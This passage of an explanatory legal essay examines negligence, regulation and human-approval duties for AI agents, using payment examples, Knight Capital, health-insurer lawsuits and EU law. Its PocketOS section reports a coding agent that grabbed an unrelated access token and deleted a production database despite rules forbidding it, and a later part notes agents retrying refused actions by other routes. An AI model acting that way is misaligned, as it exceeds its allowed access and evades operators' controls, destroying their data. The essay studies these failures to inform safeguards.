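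- If the approver caught 80% of the wrong payments instead of half, the tighter rule would prevent only four of them, worth $20,000. At these prices, it pays for itself only if the approver misses more than 30%.

Courts rarely have such figures. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) put the formula in algebra but gave no numbers. The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

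The barge's owner was claiming for damage to its own property, much as the payment company would be. It could recover in full for the collision, which the attendant could not have prevented. Hand did not require an attendant on board at all times, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", but the court thought it fair to require one during working hours in daylight. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

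He also noted that the risk varies with time and place, for instance when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. A payment rule that is adequate in an ordinary month may be too loose in the week after a supplier reports that a criminal has taken over its email account. The formula includes the harm to everyone, but the firm that pays for the tighter rule may not be the one that saves the $50,000.

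### If other firms don't have the check either

The company might reply that hardly anyone compares account numbers automatically. The standard case on this defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a decision by Hand's court that is still taught in collections such as Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. A gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost its last barge. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter. The tugs' captains missed the warnings because their own radios were broken and the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

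Only one towing line equipped all its tugs with radios. Hand still held the owner liable, because an adequate set was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to barges that could not manoeuvre. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

The decision is often cited for the idea that an entire industry can be careless. Hand said so, but he didn't need to, because some tugs had radios and others didn't, so there was no custom. He was also deciding a question of maritime law, whether the tugs were fit for the voyage, although he answered it by asking what prudent captains would have done.

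The case is still a good guide for policy checks. AWS's engine can already require an agent to look up an account number before paying into it. If such a rule is cheap and works, a company that left it off cannot defend itself by showing that many competitors did the same. It could still argue that the rule was too new or blocked too many genuine payments.

### PocketOS

Firms often assume that writing safety rules into an agent's instructions is enough. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it had a credential problem. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud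 host.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the company's side a little over a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave his company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered the data.

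| | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested | Nobody told the agent to delete a database |
| The token | Crane created it to manage web addresses and had no warning that it could delete data | It gave access to the whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but the setup did not make the choice obvious |
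| Confirmation | Railway asked for none | Its programming interface deleted at once, while its website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the volume that the agent deleted | Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere |

Both sets of rules were text in the model's input. Nothing outside the model enforced them, so in this case there was no policy check. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession. It is some evidence that the agent had the rules, but weak evidence of why it acted, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. Crane concludes that instructions of this kind are "advisory, not enforcing".

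In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) distinguishes the agent's written rules from the access it had been given. The agent broke the rules but never exceeded its access, so the parties in a negligence case would argue mostly about the access.

PocketOS is exposed to liability because Crane created the token and PocketOS kept it in a file that the agent could read. Moving it elsewhere would have taken almost no effort. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises PocketOS for this and Railway for issuing such powerful tokens. Crane had already said that nobody at PocketOS would have stored the token had they known what it could do. How good that excuse is depends partly on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted, which is disputed. Crane says they could not, while Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project. If those were available and reasonably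 easy to find, PocketOS failed to take a simple precaution.

The case against Railway is that its programming interface deleted data without a delay. Railway could argue that its customers' programs depend on immediate deletion, and that it treated this request like any other with a valid token. But its website already had a 48-hour delay, and Railway extended it to the interface within days, so the burden was probably small. Railway may also have had notice of the risk. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a deletion on 13 April, an employee explained that deletions through the interface were immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The employee quoted Railway's documentation, which warned of permanent deletion. That warning helps Railway against a customer who didn't read it, but it also shows that Railway knew the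 two routes differed.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* says that Railway appeared to admit some culpability in its post. In an American federal court, however, a claimant generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent. The rule exists so that firms don't put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit. If Railway disputed that a delay was feasible, the claimant could use the change to show that it was. The delay on the website is better evidence because it existed before the loss.

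Crane also blames Cursor, quoting documentation that described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop actions capable of destroying production systems. He reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in another of its restrictions. The documentation may support a claim that Cursor misdescribed its product, and the employee's acknowledgement would help show that Cursor knew its safeguards could fail. Crane put off discussing the model's role. He wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

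### When a statute requires the check

In stock trading, American law requires the policy check before anything goes wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to:

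- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
- block orders that break legal requirements applying before an order goes out, or that involve securities the person may not trade;
- restrict the trading systems to people and accounts that the broker has authorised;
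- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

The rule also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can hand over particular regulatory controls, but not financial ones, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better. Doing so requires a thorough review and a written contract, and the first broker remains responsible for the whole system. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

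A broker may buy software from a vendor but must understand and control the limits it applies. FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, criticises firms that relied on vendors' tools without knowing how they worked. Some were unsure of their own thresholds. A payment company that installs a policy engine and leaves every setting at its default would fail a similar standard, if one applied.

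Knight Capital was the first firm that the SEC charged under the rule. Its failure was in ordinary software, with no AI involved, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to particular decisions:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using an old function in its order-routing software but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed shares, which had told the function when to stop. Nobody retested the function.
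3. In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. No written procedure required a second person to check.
4. On 1 August a setting that was meant to activate the new code activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail as well.

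Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares were accumulating, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it, just as no software enforced PocketOS's written rules. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss because it punished Knight for inadequate controls and did not compensate anyone. The SEC found that the violation had begun by 14 July 2011, more than a year before the failure. A negligence claim requires proof that the missing check caused harm, but a regulator can act before any harm occurs and doesn't have to prove that a particular control would have prevented a particular loss.

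No comparable American rule specifies the checks an ordinary company must run on supplier payments. Listed companies must keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that money goes out only as management has authorised, but they choose the controls themselves.

### Duties that come with a safeguard

Someone with no duty to provide a safeguard can acquire a duty of care by providing one. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground off Louisiana after the light failed at a Coast Guard lighthouse, and seawater ruined the cargo. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there. But once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working, notice if it went out, and repair it or warn people. The government could therefore be liable if the tug's owner proved its allegations.

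A policy engine that lets every action through when it crashes leaves people relying on a check that has stopped working. The operator needs a way to notice the crash, and an alert that nobody reads, like Knight's 97 e-mails, would hardly count as a warning.

Many American courts apply section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts to services that protect third parties. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quoted it in *Ricci v. Quality Bakers of America Co-Op. Inc* (1983). Under that section, a person who undertakes such a service and performs it carelessly can be liable if the carelessness increased the risk, if the person had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim, or if the harm came from reliance on the service.

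Suppose the landlord with the AI-controlled boiler hires an engineering firm to write and monitor the temperature rules, and the caretaker stops the morning water tests because the firm's check is supposed to catch any problem. If the firm carelessly leaves the temperature limit switched off after an update and the water scalds a tenant, she has a good claim against the firm, even though she never dealt with it. The law firm Severson summarises a 2018 California decision that a safety consultant hired by an employer owed this kind of duty to the employees, even if the consultant had not taken over all of the employer's safety obligations.

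The duty covers only what a party undertook to do. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected a claim against a contractor, Carlisle, because Carlisle had never agreed to give a depot's workers comprehensive safety training, and general warnings or manuals did not expand what it had agreed to do. If the engineers had agreed only to write rules for detecting leaks, they would probably not be liable for the missing temperature limit. A vendor that describes its product as complete protection may find it harder to argue that its duty was limited.

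Section 324A requires physical harm, as the Kansas Court of Appeals held in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, so it will not help with most misdirected payments. A client who loses money because a consultant wrote a bad payment rule will normally need a contract with the consultant to recover it.

A deployer does not escape a duty of care by leaving out the guardrail if its agent creates the risk. A landlord who lets an agent control the hot water owes the tenants reasonable care with or without a policy check. The Coast Guard could have avoided a duty by offering no protection, because it had not created the danger to ships. The assumed duty therefore matters most for outsiders, such as consultants and monitoring services, who might otherwise owe the victim nothing.

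### Following a rule set

A company often defends itself by showing that its rules followed an industry standard, a regulator's guidance or its own written policy. This is evidence of care, sometimes strong evidence. But in 2023 a federal court in Wisconsin, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, repeated an earlier ruling that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive" in negligence cases.

The same applies when the defendant has departed from common practice. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), included in Open Casebook, a tenant was badly cut when his glass shower door shattered in 1976. The landlord's own manager agreed that since at least 1965 landlords had customarily used safety glass when replacing such doors. New York's highest court held that the jury could find the landlord negligent on this evidence, but only if it first found the custom reasonable.

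The court nevertheless ordered a new trial because the jury had heard about a statute requiring safety glass, which covered only new installations and so did not apply to this older door. Similarly, if a payment agent lost a client's money, the client could not simply hold the company to the market access rule, which applies to stockbrokers. If a statute does apply and exists to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm, many American courts treat an unexcused violation as negligence in itself. Complying with a statute does not similarly establish that a company took reasonable care, because statutes usually set only a minimum.

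Following a standard is weaker evidence of care when the standard does not address the risk that caused the loss, or when the company knew something the standard's writers did not. A company that satisfied every item in a published framework in March still has to explain why it did not change the payment rule after the two forgeries in May.

The scope of a review also matters. Before the failure, Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the market access rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. After a separate error cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed the system involved but did not broadly reconsider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

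## What the human approver can catch, and what the law expects of approval

If the company in the payment example is sued, it can point out that an employee reviewed and approved the payment. That helps only if she had a fair chance of noticing what was wrong. Researchers have tested how well people notice such errors, mostly in medicine, and courts have begun to ask whether a very quick approval counts as a decision.

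### Reviewers and wrong advice

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers in the study rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

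These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how many of the difficult cases the radiologists would have got wrong alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares clinicians' decisions with and without AI. When the AI was inaccurate, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time with the AI. Accuracy rose to 55% when the software withheld some of its predictions, but clinicians then missed more patients who needed treatment.

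Both experiments looked closely at bad advice, but a good model is rarely wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted reviews (2.3%). In 93 of those 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Without the AI, the pathologist had been right in only 12 of those 93 reviews and wrong in the other 81. The AI also helped turn 477 wrong diagnoses into correct ones.

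This result is good for patients but poor for anyone who relies on the pathologist to catch the AI's mistakes. Pathologists caught at most 27 of the 120 errors, largely because the cases the software got wrong were also hard for people. The same may happen with payments. A forged invoice that gets past the model will probably look convincing to an accounts employee, and the policy check has already removed the easy cases. If she stopped 22.5% of the wrong payments that reached her, the same rate as the pathologists, instead of half, 31 would go out each month instead of 20, and the company would lose $155,000.

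Time pressure does not necessarily make people defer to AI more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assisted estimates, they changed their estimate to follow the AI across a 25% threshold 67 times. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so bad advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of the estimates. That rate was the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were less accurate. The sample was too small for the planned statistical tests.

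Rare errors are also harder to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for targets in cluttered images, as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Errors are rarer still in the payment example, where about one request in 246 is wrong.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US military academy with the general public. One group followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a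 task from their own job. Many of the studies that found a strong effect asked paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

An accounts employee knows her job, which should help her. But unlike the experts in these studies, she has to approve 9,840 payments a month. If she worked 160 hours a month and did nothing else, she would have just under a minute for each.

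### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to supervising the work as a whole.

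A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. In the payment example, a perfect approver would approve 9,800 of the 9,840 requests, or 99.6%. An approver who catches only half of the wrong payments would approve 99.8%. A claimant's lawyer would therefore prove very little by showing a jury the second figure. To measure how careful its approver is, a company has to add known errors to the queue and count how many she stops.

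The reason for an approval is also hard to infer afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust. Refusals have limits too, because they often block one action while the agent keeps pursuing the same goal. One person in the study refused several requests, and the agent tried another way to do the same thing.

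*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

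The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Refusing a request on an approval screen usually takes extra work too, because approving takes one click and refusing means calling the supplier.

Some products avoid approval fatigue by replacing the human approver. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the main alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents is often a second language model that reviews the requests, and that users may have little or no control over it. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some of the actions they should have stopped. A firm that uses such a reviewer can't argue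 that a human approved the action.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system often absorbs the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the reputation of the technology and the firm behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled an aircraft that they seldom flew by hand at that altitude. Much of the public account focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

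A fatal accident in Arizona came close to her description. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes with watching a machine. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

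Elish worries that the wrong person will be held responsible. A decision chain makes this more likely, because the approver's name is on the record beside the action. Her concern is nearly the reverse of the *responsibility gap*, a term that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) traces to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who worried that nobody would be responsible for a machine whose behaviour its maker could not predict.

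Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) think problems often begin when a law or a company adds a person to an automated decision without deciding what that person's role is. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine roles, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, justifying a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, and taking the blame. To correct errors, a person needs information, time and the power to say no, but they can take the blame with almost none of these.

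An approver who is expected to catch forged invoices needs to see the supplier's previous account number next to the new one, and she needs permission to hold a payment past its due date. If the screen shows her only a name and an amount, she can approve the payment but can't do the checking the company expects of her. A written description of her role would also give a court something to measure the company against.

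Ben Green (2022) doubts that better job descriptions will be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 policies and found that they relied on abilities people mostly don't have. He also argues that such policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can add a human reviewer to software it could not defend on its merits and present the result as safe. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before deploying it.

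Green's argument is strongest when the reviewer makes a bad system acceptable. It doesn't show that firms should remove the approver from a system they are going to run anyway. In the payment example, an approver who misses half the wrong payments still prevents $100,000 of losses a month. She can also deal with cases that no rule covers, for example by remembering that a supplier closed last year. People affected by a decision can argue with an approver, who can consider facts the software never received. How much this helps depends on whether the approver is free to change the outcome, which is the central question in two lawsuits against American health insurers.

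### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, a large health insurer, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, alleging that PxDx picked out claims that failed preset criteria and that Cigna's doctors then rejected them in batches without opening the files. According to the complaint, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

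This decision chain had a rule check and a human approver, but no AI model proposing anything. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefit plans.

Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm and issued the denials. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), which assumed that the patients' allegations were true. Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and he wrote that the plan's plain language does not allow this. A California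 statute also allows only a qualified health professional to deny care on medical grounds, and he found that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The patients lost several other points:

- Drozd dismissed everyone's claim for the unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the terms of their plans that covered the treatments.
- Three of the six could not challenge the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter, and there were no such letters for them.
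- One man, Randall Rentsch, sued too late on some of his claims. A letter had told him years earlier that PxDx had processed his claim.

Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the surviving legal claims are for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to run the plan in its members' interests) and for unfair competition under California law. Both challenge how Cigna reviewed insurance claims, so the patients can win an order to change the procedure without proving that Cigna should have paid for any particular scan or test.

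By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides said Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October to let them represent a larger class of patients, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

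### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the second case, software made a prediction and the parties dispute who made the decision. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the US public health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar ones and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

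The patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide coverage and required employees to follow it or risk losing their jobs. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, another part of the company, said the tool is "used as a guide" to inform providers and families, according to Becker's in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

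The complaint states that patients won over 90% of their appeals against denials. This figure is often cited as the AI's "error rate", but Potter notes that, by the complaint's account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 1,000 denials, about two would be appealed and both would probably be overturned, which is little evidence about the other 998, especially as the patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases. Still, if a second reviewer reverses nearly every appealed decision, the first review was probably not thorough.

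Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care, and a court can compare that promise with what happened without regulating Medicare.

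The remaining dispute is about evidence. In the same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgment, how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board had discussed. She did not require the source code or the data behind the tool. That choice is sensible if the question is whether the human reviewers were free to disagree, because an employee's bonus scheme can be better evidence of that than the code.

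Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients must ask to represent a class by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a regulator has on file. The defence matters because the patients want to recover part of what they paid for their insurance. They object that the company waited too long to raise it (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

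Neither court has decided what happened, but both have let the cases proceed, largely because the insurer promised that a clinician would decide. A payment company that tells its clients "a member of our team reviews every transfer" makes a similar promise. If the reviewer approves transfers without examining them, a client may be able to sue for breach of contract without showing that better review is standard in the industry.

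### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law permits them or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Firms have often argued that Article 22 does not apply because a human signs off at the end.

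The EU Court of Justice limited that argument on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a German applicant a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It explained the method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that it only supplied information and the bank decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would owe her an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

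In a decision chain, a model's proposal can therefore count as the decision even if an employee approves it, and even if another firm made the model. The ruling leaves open how much reliance on the proposal counts as "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on it strongly enough, but it is unclear whether a lender that overrules the score 15% of the time does.

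Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and it said that employees had reviewed each case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew, what qualified them or what they had considered. A firm that claims meaningful human review therefore needs evidence of it, and a log entry marked "approved" is weak evidence.

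Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would not help a corporate supplier or a firm that lost money on a wrong payment.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act regulates the approver's working conditions more directly, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. They do not include an agent that pays supplier invoices.

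Article 14 requires the provider, usually the application builder, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risk and autonomy. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is reasonable, but a warning alone will not give them more time or better information. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, but for some biometric identification systems, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

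Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A rule that staff must stay within 1% of the software's prediction would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that overseers have authority.

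Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not give an injured person a claim for damages, but she could use a breach as evidence of carelessness under national law. If the breach concerns product safety, she could also use it to invoke the product liability directive's presumption of a defect.

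### How jurors judge a person who used AI

In an American negligence case, a jury may have to decide whether the approver was careless. For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Versions of the case differed in what the AI had found. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

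| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse after disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong made little difference, as the gap between the first two rows was not statistically significant. In some versions, the radiologist looked better when participants learned how often the AI made mistakes, so a defendant who ignored a warning has reason to tell the jury about the AI's false alarms.

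In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and the patient was harmed. Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no comparable benefit.

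Participants in both experiments answered alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. But the results suggest that a reviewer who worries about being sued is safer going along with the software, at least when it recommends something ordinary. That incentive is troubling because the value of a human reviewer lies in the cases where she disagrees. A payment approver risks less by disagreeing, since refusing a good payment usually causes only a delay. The caretaker in the hot-water case would have faced a real risk if he had overridden a warning from the agent that the water was too hot.

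### When the approver pays

An employee who approves a bad action can be personally liable, but this happens less often than many approvers fear. Liability depends on the kind of loss and who is seeking compensation.

If the loss arises from a contract, the approver normally owes nothing to the other party, because she acted for her company, the other party knew it was dealing with the company, and only the company is bound by the contract. If she approves a transfer to a fraudster and the real supplier remains unpaid, the supplier can claim the price from her employer but not from her. A negligence claim against her will rarely succeed either, because she owes the duty to check invoices carefully to her employer. Under American agency law, a breach of that duty doesn't by itself make her liable to outsiders.

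However, an employee who carelessly causes physical injury is liable even if he was doing exactly what his job required. The scalded tenant could therefore sue the caretaker who approved 70°C while people were using the showers. The landlord would also be liable, because the caretaker was acting in the course of his employment. The tenant would normally sue the landlord, who has insurance and more money. Some countries protect employees further. France has generally shielded them from claims by outsiders since a 2000 decision of its highest civil court, provided they stayed within the task their employer had given them.

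The employer may then want its money back from the approver. English and American law traditionally allow such claims, but employers seldom bring them, partly because they are bad for morale and few employees could pay. California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. German labour courts usually make the employee pay nothing for slight carelessness, a share for ordinary carelessness, and all or most of the loss for gross carelessness or intent. Under the German rule, an approver who missed one forged invoice among 246 requests would probably pay nothing or only a share of the loss.

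She is much more exposed in a few situations:

- She approves a payment that she knows is fraudulent, or takes a bribe to do so. She is then liable for her own deliberate wrong, and she may face prosecution.
- She is a doctor or another professional who owes a duty directly to the patient or client. A hospital's software does not remove that duty, and a licensing board can discipline her separately.
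- She works as an independent contractor, so the company that hired her generally doesn't have to pay for her carelessness.

Criminal liability usually requires more than a missed error. When an AI agent hires people to carry out parts of a crime, Krook expects their guilt to depend mainly on what they knew. An approver deceived by a forged invoice does not intend to help the forger. But as Vasquez's conviction shows, some offences require only recklessness, particularly when someone dies.

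A company's records may name the approver as the owner of the decision, but that doesn't change what she owes to outsiders. Most approvers in the crumple zone that Elish describes risk their jobs and reputations, while their employers pay the damages.

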